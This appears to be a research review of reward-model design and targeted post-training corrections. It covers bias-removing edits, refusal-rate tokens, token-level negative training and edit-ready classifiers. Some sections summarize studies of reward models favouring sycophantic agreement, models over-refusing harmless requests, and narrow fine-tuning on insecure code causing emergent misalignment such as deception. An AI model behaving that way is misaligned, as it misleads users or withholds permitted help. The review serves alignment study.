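Umer and colleagues argue that a reward with several dimensions also needs less repair in the first place. When developers train a policy on a single score, they say, it tends to improve whichever quality the score is most sensitive to and to get worse on the others. Their alternative builds on an existing design, the General Preference Model, which represents each response by k pairs of numbers. If one pair is (a₁, a₂) for response A and (b₁, b₂) for response B, A's lead on that dimension is

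a₂b₁ − a₁b₂.

A weighted sum of the k leads replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike a single score, the sum can represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The model still learns from ordinary comparisons, and nobody labels the dimensions, so the training target is as coarse as before and only the model's output is finer. When there are three dimensions, Umer and colleagues describe them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

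During policy training, the method compares several responses to each prompt, rescales every dimension to the same spread, and adds the dimensions using weights λ. Umer and colleagues then consider a policy that gains on one dimension and loses on all the others. They prove that its total falls if

(sum of its weighted losses) > (its weighted gain).

With three equally weighted dimensions, a policy that gains 1.5 on one ends up with a lower total if it loses 1.0 on each of the other two, but a higher total if it loses only 0.5 on each. The condition only restates that the total is lower, so the proof doesn't show how often it holds. A single score equal to the same sum would rank the two policies in the same order. Umer and colleagues contrast their method with a single score that already ranks the exploiting policy higher, which assumes the failure they want to avoid. The more substantial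 claim is that rescaling makes the condition more likely to hold, because a dimension can't gain influence just by producing larger numbers. But padding an answer would still raise the total if it didn't lower the scores on the other dimensions.

The single-score and multi-dimensional reward models learned from the same comparisons, which controls for differences in training data. Umer and colleagues used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the resulting answers with its own. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 41.9% with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. With the multi-dimensional model, it was 44.2% using one dimension, 56.5% using three, and slightly below that using six.

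Some of this gain comes from how the method uses the dimensions. Rescaling them all together instead of separately reduced the gain by about 4 points. A controller that lowers the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate added 3.7 points, and it has nothing to rebalance when there is only one dimension. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a quality that the preference model doesn't represent. They didn't test whether a developer could use the dimensions to repair a particular fault. A developer attempting such a repair would first have to work out what each unlabeled dimension means, and would face much the same problem with a single score.

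### Finding a criterion inside a single score

*From Weights to Words* describes a way to find and name the criteria automatically. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, and compares options on each. A simple regression then finds the direction in a text model's features that best predicts each dimension. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with about 450 people judging moral dilemmas and another 450 choosing movies. The preference model predicted people's other choices better when limited to the named dimensions than when limited to the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies.

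Participants could also correct the model's guesses about what they liked. Letting them accept or remove a guess raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas, but made no reliable difference for movies (−0.7 points). Letting them choose a level, from "skip" to "love", added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for movies. People preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in every case, even when the corrections had not improved the predictions, so a repair can look right to the person making it and still have little effect on accuracy.

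Other methods look for directions without naming them first. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts directions from ordinary comparisons and points out that any preference is a weighted sum of them. Any complete set of perpendicular directions has this property, so it doesn't show that each direction corresponds to a criterion people would recognize. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the reward from sparse features, so changing one feature's weight affects only responses in which that feature is active. This requires building a new reward model, whereas *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse features to suppress formatting preferences in existing ones.

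### Editing the reward head

In *HARVE* (2026), Liu, Bo and colleagues made pairs of responses with the same length and structure, one good and one with a single flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. They tested eight single-score reward models and chose the three or four flaws that each one handled worst. For each flaw, they took the pairs in which the flawed response scored higher and averaged the difference in features. They then changed the reward head to

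w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of the head that lies along these average differences. Setting α to 1 removes that part. The best value was above 1 for every model, so the edited heads slightly penalize these directions instead of ignoring them. The method needs little data, since there were only about 20 training pairs for each flaw.

After the edit, the smallest model scored the good response higher in 85.5% of pairs for the targeted flaws, up from 53.2%. The largest model did so in 88.4%, up from 73.2%. For the other flaws, the average changed by −1.9 to +4.4 points, depending on the model. Some side effects were larger on RM-Bench, a separate test. In one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on math.

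In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to seven chosen attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses and assigned one of its features to each attribute. The feature for length had to follow natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a response was deliberately lengthened or shortened.

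Next, they computed the direction C in the reward model's features that varies together with each attribute. The edit is

w_new = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

The value of λ was chosen to change the scores as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons within a limit. For a new dataset, BiasReducer picks the attributes that most influence the scores and combines up to four edits. This step uses the responses but not data on which ones people preferred.

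| Accuracy averaged over five reward models | Original | Better of two retraining methods | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

An edit to one layer thus did better on average than further training of the whole model. But in every pair in Arena-StyleConflict, people preferred the shorter response, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. RM-Bench-Hard likewise contains only pairs in which the better response has the plainer style. Gains on these tests show that the edit weakened the preference for length and formatting, but not that the edited model judges quality more accurately when the longer answer is better. Even on Arena-StyleConflict, three of the five edited models chose correctly less than half the time.

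Finding the attribute was not enough to edit it. A single edit using C gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three tests, but only about half a point on each when Liu, Miao and colleagues instead used the autoencoder's direction for each attribute.

### Where linear edits fail

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on five reward models, with some successes and a clear failure. Removing directions for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list reduced all three biases in most of the models and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by less than one point.

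Some of these directions also carry useful information. A good reward model should favor a confident tone when the answer is right. In one model that already did this fairly well, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35. Removing half of the confidence direction left the correlation unchanged, but removing the whole direction lowered it to 0.13.

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly without help and added a user's suggestion. The models favored agreement in 24% to 63% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, and in 60% to more than 99% when it was right. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. BiasReducer's results on sycophancy don't contradict this finding, because none of its three benchmarks is designed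 to detect the trade-off.

A separate score for agreement would have the same problem, since lowering its weight reduces the reward for agreeing whether or not the user is right. Agreement is a coarse target for this repair, even if it is one of twenty separate scores. The developer needs a score for agreeing with false claims, or at least a reliable score for accuracy.

### Redirecting the score with examples or descriptions

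A developer can avoid editing a reward model by building one that takes its criteria from its input. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a model called ICRM to read example comparisons before scoring a new response. ICRM gives each response a score and a measure of confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two responses' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other, and the confidence determines how tightly the model's estimate is concentrated around that probability. An extra term in the loss pulls the model toward having no preference, more strongly when it has seen few examples.

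On RM-Bench, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 70.2% without examples, so ICRM's advantage is that examples can change what it prefers. When Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the preferences in the examples, ICRM followed the reversed standard in up to 89% of new pairs. Ordinary reward models gained nothing from the same examples. ICRM also learned from plain comparisons without separate criteria, which suggests that a model trained on a coarse target can still be redirected later if training teaches it to use examples.

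But reversing a whole standard is a much broader change than correcting one criterion. In a test closer to the narrower change, Hong, Tang and Wang mixed examples that favored answering harmless requests with examples that favored refusing dangerous ones. As the share of examples that favored answering rose, the model got better at recognizing when to answer and worse at recognizing when to refuse.

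A model can also misjudge what a user wants when given a description of it, especially a long one. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, created 288 user profiles, each with about 200 statements about values and four about style. They asked two trained reward models and four general language models to pick the response each user would prefer. Given the full profile, the best model was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly under that condition.

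When one response matched the user's values, the other matched the preferred style, and the prompt did not say which mattered more, all six models chose style more often, by an average of 33 points. They did so even when the profile contained only four statements of each kind. With a long profile, the model has to find the relevant criterion itself, and it often picks the wrong one.

### When the separate scores are correlated

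One objection to separate scores is that they may be strongly correlated. Helpful answers tend to be clear and accurate too, and a judge who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines both causes in essay scoring. Scores for different traits of the same essay correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 when language models did the scoring, and at 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters. Most of this correlation is real, because good writers do well on several traits. After a statistical adjustment, the average correlation for the language models was 0.26, though according to the study such figures depend heavily on the method of adjustment.

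A real correlation between honesty and helpfulness does limited harm to a repair. Changing the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8 changes each total by half the difference between the honesty and helpfulness scores. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the change has a standard deviation of 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.32 when their correlation is 0.8. The repair then affects fewer responses, but these are the ones where the two scores differ, which is where the developer wanted a change. The main harm comes earlier, in training, because the model has fewer examples from which to learn the difference between the two criteria.

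A halo effect is more damaging. Suppose the judge moves each score halfway toward the response's average. Response A gets 2.5 for helpfulness and 1.5 for honesty instead of 3 and 1, and B gets 1.25 and 1.75 instead of 1 and 2. With the repaired weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 1.70 and B scores 1.65, so the dishonest answer still wins even though the developer chose the right weights.

Judging each criterion in a separate request is a common precaution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it in its main tests. It can't remove real correlations between criteria, which seem to be strong in language-model responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured independence on a scale where 1 means a dimension is uncorrelated with the others and 0 means it is redundant. The average was between 0.84 and 0.90 for dilemmas, movies and wines, but only 0.54 for language-model responses,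 where the dimensions included clarity, structure and depth.

Correlation also affects edits to a single score. BiasReducer's direction for length includes whatever tends to accompany length in its source data. If longer answers in that data are also more complete, the edit reduces the reward for completeness. With either design, the developer needs examples that have one quality without the other, such as long answers that leave something out and short ones that don't.

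## After training on a coarse reward, can one behavior be changed without changing others?

Developers can sometimes change one behavior of a trained language model without changing most others, usually by including examples of what should stay the same. Repairing a flawed reward model does not change the language model's behavior by itself, because the language model uses the reward only during training. Its weights keep the effects of the flawed reward until developers train it again.

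### What retraining inherits from the old reward

When developers train a policy on a reward, they usually also penalize it for moving away from the model it started as. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of this training as

π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Because the reward is in an exponent, a response with a slightly higher reward than another can be much more probable.

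The reward model in the earlier example gave a helpful but dishonest answer 2.4 points and a more honest one 1.3. After the repair, it gives them 1.4 and 1.8. Suppose β is 5 and the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. Training on the old reward makes the dishonest answer about 245 times as likely as the honest one (e^5.5). If the developer goes back to the starting model and trains on the repaired reward, the honest answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the dishonest one (e^2). But if the developer continues from the policy trained on the old reward and penalizes distance from it, the dishonest answer is still about 33 times as likely, because the new training divides the old odds by only 7.4.

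The developer could also continue from the existing policy while still penalizing distance from the original starting model. The optimum is then the right policy, but training may take a long time to reach it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by scoring the policy's own responses, and at odds of 245 to 1 against the honest answer, a batch of eight responses would include it only about 3% of the time. These figures come from the formula, not from measuring an actual repair.

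### Training toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues measured how well people can still redirect a model after one-sided training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open, that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. The training signal, whether a label or a reward, depended only on which side an answer reflected.

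They then tested the models on new questions in three ways. The default is the side a model picks without instructions. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows an instruction to take either side. Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer matches a description of each side. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 after supervised training, in which the model learns the chosen answers directly:

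| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The loss was just as large on questions about work and family, two topics the researchers had left out of training. But the 0.9% overstates the loss. When the model answered in its own words, another language model rated its answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When the requested side was the one training opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for that side on average, even though it almost never picked the matching option in a multiple-choice question. All of the training was multiple-choice, so part of the damage may be specific to that format.

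The last column of the table shows the study's closest test of a correction. The researchers took the models that had lost their steerability and trained them only to say which answer matched a description, for both sides. Steerability returned, and most models kept their trained default, but the side effects varied across the twelve models. One picked its trained side on only 35% of questions afterward, and another gave a usable free-form answer only 21% of the time. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

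A model can have a strong default and still be steerable. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting of β, but steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest setting and fell below 25% at the highest. Developers who want a firm default may therefore be able to keep the model steerable by training it less forcefully.

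None of these experiments varies how granular the training objective is. The target separates the two sides of each value but always favors the same side. A set of detailed scores that all favored one side might do similar damage.

### Protecting a chosen mix of views

Llama-3.1, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward, picked the rewarded side by default on 52% of questions at β = 5 and 91% at β = 100. Steerability fell during training at every β, and it fell faster when β was larger. These figures are less certain than those for supervised training, because many of the trained models put most of their probability on something other than the two answer letters.

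Dierking and colleagues propose an alternative called stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) · D(policy, starting model) − (1/η) · D(mix of views, target mix).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A smaller η gives the target mix more weight. Suppose two views are equally common in both the starting model and the target, and one earns 0.3 more reward. At β = 100, ordinary training would, at its theoretical optimum, make the higher-reward view about ten trillion (e^30) times as likely as the other. With η = 1, the extra penalty reduces this ratio to 1.35.

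The researchers rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for another. In one run, they rewarded competitive achievement over cooperation, and the model's default preference for competitive achievement rose from 43% at the first saved checkpoint to 97% at the end. The divergence between its views on hierarchy and the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In a second run, the default preference for the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence on the other value fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

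Default collapse on the rewarded value was therefore about as strong as with a single objective, although the two sets of runs used different starting models and question formats. The extra penalty helped only the value that had a target, so a developer would have to know in advance which behaviors will need protection. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether these models could still be steered, and a balanced default doesn't guarantee that a model will follow instructions to take one side.

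### Adjusting refusals by category

Developers often need to adjust how readily a model refuses, because a model that declines too many harmless questions is annoying to use and the standards for refusing change over time. The usual fix is to train again with a different share of refusals in the data. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that the effects of such training can spread well beyond the questions it targets. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on general instructions and up to 2,000 refusals from one category, questions that were unclear about dates or concerned events after the model's training data ended. The refusal rate rose from about 0% to 15% on ordinary trivia questions and from about 40% to 50% in other refusal categories. Training on as few as 200 refusals raised both rates.

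Adding one contrast example for every refusal prevented this spread. Each contrast example paired a question about a dated event the model knew about with a normal answer. Without these examples, the model had seen factual questions it should refuse but few it should answer.

The main method in the study lets developers adjust how often a model refuses without training it further. The researchers put a special token at the start of every training response, one for refusals and another for normal answers. The model learns to produce this token before the rest of its response, and the probability it gives the refusal token measures its tendency to refuse. The developer sets a threshold T, and the model refuses when the probability exceeds T. If the probability is 0.3, the model refuses at T = 0.1 and answers at T = 0.5.

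In a finer version, each of five categories has its own refusal token. The categories are requests that treat the model as a person, indeterminate questions, incomplete questions, unsafe requests and requests that the model can't support. Jain and colleagues trained both versions on the same data, about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples alongside general conversations. They then lowered the threshold either for the single token or for two of the category tokens, those for "person" and "indeterminate":

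| Share refused | Single token, normal use | Single token, T = 0.1 | Category tokens, normal use | Category tokens, T = 0.1 for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 87.8% | 93.8% | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Indeterminate | 85.8% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| Incomplete | 90.7% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Unsafe | 99.5% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Unsupported | 90.4% | 94.8% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
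| Similar but acceptable requests | 13.3% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% |

The single token made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and refusals of requests it should have answered rose by nearly 10 points. The category tokens raised refusals in the two chosen categories by 5 and 8 points and barely changed refusals of acceptable requests. However, refusals of unsupported requests, which were not a chosen category, also rose by about 4 points. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same requests they used to report these results, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new requests.

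This is one of the few comparisons in language models that keep the examples fixed and make only the training target finer. The benefit may come only from having a separate output to adjust, as with a classifier that has its own label for "girl".

How well the tokens work also depends on how well the categories divide real requests. When Jain and colleagues blocked one category token at a time, refusals in that category usually fell with little effect on the others, except in the "person" category. A request for stock tips in that category, for example, could also count as unsafe or as needing current information, so the model often refused it under another token. The token also doesn't fully determine the response. Of 323 responses that began with the token for a normal answer, a judge classified 46 as refusals. And blocking a refusal token can't remove refusals that the model learned from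 ordinary training data without the token.

### A policy that takes the reward as an input

Category tokens let a developer adjust one kind of response, but a policy can also learn to take the whole objective as an input. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) tested this with simulated robots. The robots' rewards combine several components, such as forward progress and a penalty for movement. The training system stores each component separately, so it can recalculate the reward for a past action with different weights on the components.

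The policy takes these weights as input along with its observations, so it can learn to act differently under each version of the reward. In the experiments, the robots gathered experience only under the main objective, and about half of the training updates used an alternative reward calculated from that experience.

The researchers then requested other running speeds, standing heights or movement costs without further training. The average score on these objectives was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for policies trained on one reward. In three sets of standard tasks, the extra rewards also improved performance on the main objective, often by about 10%. When they trained on several rewards without indicating to the policy which one applied, performance dropped.

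This supports keeping the components of a reward separate, as long as the policy also learns how to respond when their weights change. Merely recording the components would not make an ordinary policy adjustable. The method worked less well as the requested objective moved further from the main one, because the robots had gathered less experience relevant to it. The scores measure how well a policy meets each new objective as a whole, not whether changing one weight leaves unrelated behavior unchanged. Results from simulated robots also may not carry over to language models.

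### Marking tokens instead of whole answers

The correction signal can differ in granularity from the original reward. If one sentence in an otherwise good answer is insulting, a developer can reject the whole answer or mark only the insulting words. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, argue for marking the words. Removing whole answers also removes the acceptable text around the problem, so a model may get worse at topics that often appear near such problems. They cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text hurt language models most on text that mentioned minority groups.

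Their method defines the smallest change that prevents an unwanted token. It sets that token's probability to zero and increases all the others in proportion:

p_new(token) ∝ p_old(token) if the token is acceptable, and 0 otherwise.

If the model gives an insult a probability of 0.5 and two acceptable words 0.3 and 0.2, the target probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Where the developer has marked nothing, the target is the model's original distribution. Older losses lower the insult's probability without specifying how to redistribute it, so a model could satisfy them by giving one acceptable word a probability of 1 and the other 0.

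The researchers tested this on T5, a language model with 220 million weights, that they had trained to reply to online comments. An automatic classifier marked the toxic words in its replies. All the methods in this table used those marks, and each reduced toxic replies by at least 75%:

| Method | Toxic replies | Similarity to original replies (0–100) | Replies identical to the original | Stray question marks |
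|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2% | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20% | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 40% | 3 |

Targeted negative training removed more toxicity and changed less of everything else. Even so, it altered 60% of all replies, though only 8% of the original replies contained toxic text. Marking individual tokens did not confine the change to replies that contained marked tokens.

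The advantage was also smaller on another task, preventing invented details in news summaries. The only version of the method reported at a similar level of reduction scored 49.2 for similarity, slightly below the 50.3 for unlikelihood training, but it produced far fewer stray question marks. In a larger, billion-weight model, the method had trouble removing more than half of the invented details.

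These comparisons are mainly evidence that the newer loss is better, because the older losses also used token-level marks. But Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi report that training on filtered data changed the summaries well beyond the intended correction, which is more direct evidence against whole-answer signals. In both cases, they corrected the same original model, so the results don't show whether a finer original objective would have made the correction easier.

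### When a narrow correction changes much more

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more extreme example of a narrow signal with broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer might use the same procedure to correct one behavior, although the training in this case was harmful by design and not a correction.

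Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more systematically. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated the change as

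Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 50% of tests before training and 70% afterward, Δ is 0.4. The average Δ across datasets and behaviors ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the harmful answers, not the narrow subject alone, caused the change.

The size of the effect clearly depends on the model, but the study can't fully explain why. The fine-tuning method changed only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B, which may be why its behavior hardly changed. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may come from reduced ability rather than a change in behavior. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

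A single overall score can hide side effects, as can the average accuracies for sibling classes. Earlier studies usually reported the share of harmful answers to the same eight questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Training on insecure code gave an average score of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

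### Why a general change may be easier to learn

A narrow dataset contains examples from one area and usually none from elsewhere. Suppose a model's tendency to give risky advice is w₁g + w₂f, where g equals 1 whenever a user asks for advice and f equals 1 only when the advice is about finance. If every training example is a finance question, both features always equal 1, and training raises w₁ and w₂ equally. Once the tendency reaches 1, both weights are 0.5, so the tendency on a medical question, where only g equals 1, is 0.5.

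If the model represents "advice" twice as strongly, so that g equals 2, training ends with w₁ at 0.4 and w₂ at 0.2, and the tendency on medical questions is 0.8. Adding medical questions with safe answers would push w₁ toward 0 and w₂ toward 1. Real models are far more complicated, but this invented example shows how a general change can lower the training loss quickly and how contrast examples can narrow it.

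Several results fit this account. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on a shared internal direction. Soligo and colleagues argue that this general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than one restricted to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run that learned the financial task at least as well as another but behaved better outside that task. The largest such difference shrank as they collected more test answers, so they found no clear example. They tested only one model and one dataset, and other training methods might still find a narrower solution.

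Reddy and colleagues calculated the weight changes (gradients) that 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code would cause, and compared them with those from harmful answers about other subjects. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers more closely than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Insecure code and harmful advice thus push some of the same weights in similar directions. But both models were already misaligned, so the overlap could partly result from the fine-tuning.

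How well a model already performs a task may also affect whether its behavior can be changed in one subject area alone. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial data, misalignment spread further between subject areas on tasks the model had learned well. One possible reason is that the model uses the same computations for such a task in every area. If so, the shared computations that help the model generalize would also make it harder to correct in only one area.

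The effect may be less stable than these explanations suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. Much of the apparent rapid recovery from misalignment after training on a few good examples came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A correction that seems to work after a few examples may therefore have changed something superficial.

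Most developers also train on much more varied data than these experiments use. The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* points out that varied data constrain behavior that a narrow dataset leaves unconstrained, so the results may not apply to a company's full training process. They apply more directly to a quick correction that uses only examples of the unwanted behavior.

Fine-tuning a model to change one behavior can also affect how it processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was about something else. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning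 data removed most of these traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended change less well.

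## Can a model be trained so that later fine-grained edits work?

After a model is trained, examples of behavior that should stay the same can keep a correction narrow. Developers can also use such examples during training, to rehearse corrections. If rehearsal makes fine-grained edits work in a classifier that still gives only broad answers, coarse output labels need not prevent later corrections.

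### Rehearsing the correction of one picture

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, rehearsed corrections of single pictures. At each training step, they gave a picture a random new label and took up to ten gradient steps toward that label, which produced temporary weights θ′. They then adjusted the original weights θ to reduce

L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc.

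L_base is the ordinary classification loss. L_edit measures how far the requested label still trails the most probable one under θ′, and is zero if the correction worked. L_loc measures how much the correction changed the predictions for other pictures. The two constants set how much each term counts. The result of the gradient steps depends smoothly on θ, so training can adjust θ to make the correction work better.

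The researchers tested this with 1,000 corrections to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary network, correcting the output for one picture by plain gradient descent changed the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 points. A better update rule, applied to only some of the layers, reduced this change to 1.77 points without rehearsal. Rehearsal reduced it further to 0.86 points and left the network's error rate before editing at 6.3%. Giving L_loc ten times the weight reduced the change to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before editing to 7.2%. Training with rehearsal took about 2.5 times as long.

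On ImageNet, they added a layer to an existing ResNet-18 and trained the network further, with and without rehearsal. The damage was 0.57 points with rehearsal and 2.80 without it, so the extra layer and the extra training do not explain the gain.

In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, correcting the answer for one picture did the most damage to the answers for other pictures in the same class. With rehearsal, the effects of a correction depended less on the picture's original class, and Sinitsin and colleagues suggest that the network had learned features that protect other members of that class. A developer needs this kind of separation between siblings, but the evidence for it is a two-dimensional plot of the edits.

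*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) lists several drawbacks of rehearsal. The method changes the model itself, so the original predictions may not stay the same. Limiting those changes requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory, and developers have to repeat the training for every new model.

### Edit-Ready Training

Ropinski and Kranz rehearsed corrections to whole concepts and tested them with language models that edit a classifier's weights. The editor receives the network's responses to a few pictures of the concept and to 64 reference pictures, but not the pictures. It has no access to gradients, and it can run the network at most 20 times, read weights 30 times and make 8 edits. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly changed the classifier's head, using the few features that differed most between the concept and the reference pictures. Edit-Ready Training (ERT) rehearses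 edits of this kind.

Suppose the concept is "girl" and the rehearsed request is to move it from "people" to some other label. ERT averages the features of four pictures of girls, subtracts the average for the reference pictures, and uses the difference as the direction d. In a second version of the edit, d marks only the eight features with the largest differences. The edit adds βd to the new label's weights and subtracts βd from those of "people", with

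β = (m + 1) / (2μ·d).

Here m is the average lead of "people" over the new label on the four pictures, and μ·d is the overlap of the pictures' average features with d. If the lead is 5 and the overlap is 1.5, β is 2. The edit then shifts the lead by 6, which puts the new label ahead by 1.

ERT next evaluates the edited network with the loss

L = L_base + λ₁L_query + λ₂L_reference.

L_query is the cross-entropy for the new label on four other pictures of girls, not used to compute the edit. L_reference measures how far the predictions for the reference pictures have moved. The edit is computed from the features by a formula, so the gradient of this loss passes through it to every weight in the network. Training updates the original weights and discards the edited head. The classifier still labels girls as "people", but its features should now allow a small edit to separate them from boys.

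Someone must know which pictures show girls in order to rehearse moving them, so ERT's training objective includes fine distinctions even though the output labels stay broad. ERT therefore does not show what coarse labels alone can achieve. However, the concepts that the language models later moved were not among those rehearsed, so any gain on them means that rehearsing some distinctions helped with others. In a comparison on bird species, rehearsals that included the species later moved raised Opus's average net score by 0.08 and made no difference for GPT-6 Astra.

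### Where rehearsal helps

The study covers nine combinations of task, picture collection and network. These are the net scores for five of them, and the average over all nine:

| Correction | Output labels | Astra, standard training | Astra, ERT | Opus, standard training | Opus, ERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species (Waterbirds, ResNet-18) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Move a bird species (Waterbirds, vision transformer) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
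| Fix misclassified sketches (PACS, ResNet-18) | 7 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Move a subclass (CIFAR-100, ResNet-18) | 20 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fix a confusion between two classes (Entity-30, ResNet-50) | 30 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Average of all nine | – | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

ERT helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. The table can't isolate the effect of the number of labels, because the images and the kinds of correction also differ between datasets. Waterbirds has the fewest labels, landbird and waterbird, and was among the hardest to edit, which fits the idea that coarse labels make later edits harder. But PACS was easy to edit with seven labels, and Entity-30 was hard with thirty.

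A version of Editable Neural Networks that rehearses gradient steps on the head averaged 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus, which is not a statistically reliable difference from ERT. Ropinski and Kranz also retrained ERT with several variations of the rehearsed edit, and none made a reliable difference, so rehearsal seems to improve the features for small edits in general.

Nearly all of the gain came from edits that worked more often. With Opus, average success rose from 64% to 78%, but the average side effect also rose, from 4.3% to 5.7%, and was higher in eight of the nine combinations. The editor chooses how strong to make each edit and may have stopped earlier on standard networks, so this increase doesn't show that ERT makes edits less precise. Comparing side effects at equal success would settle this. The scores also don't separate pictures of sibling subclasses from other pictures.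 After ERT, moving a CIFAR-100 subclass with ResNet-18 changed the predictions for 4.6% of the other test pictures. Siblings make up only 4% of those pictures, so the average could hide severe damage to them.

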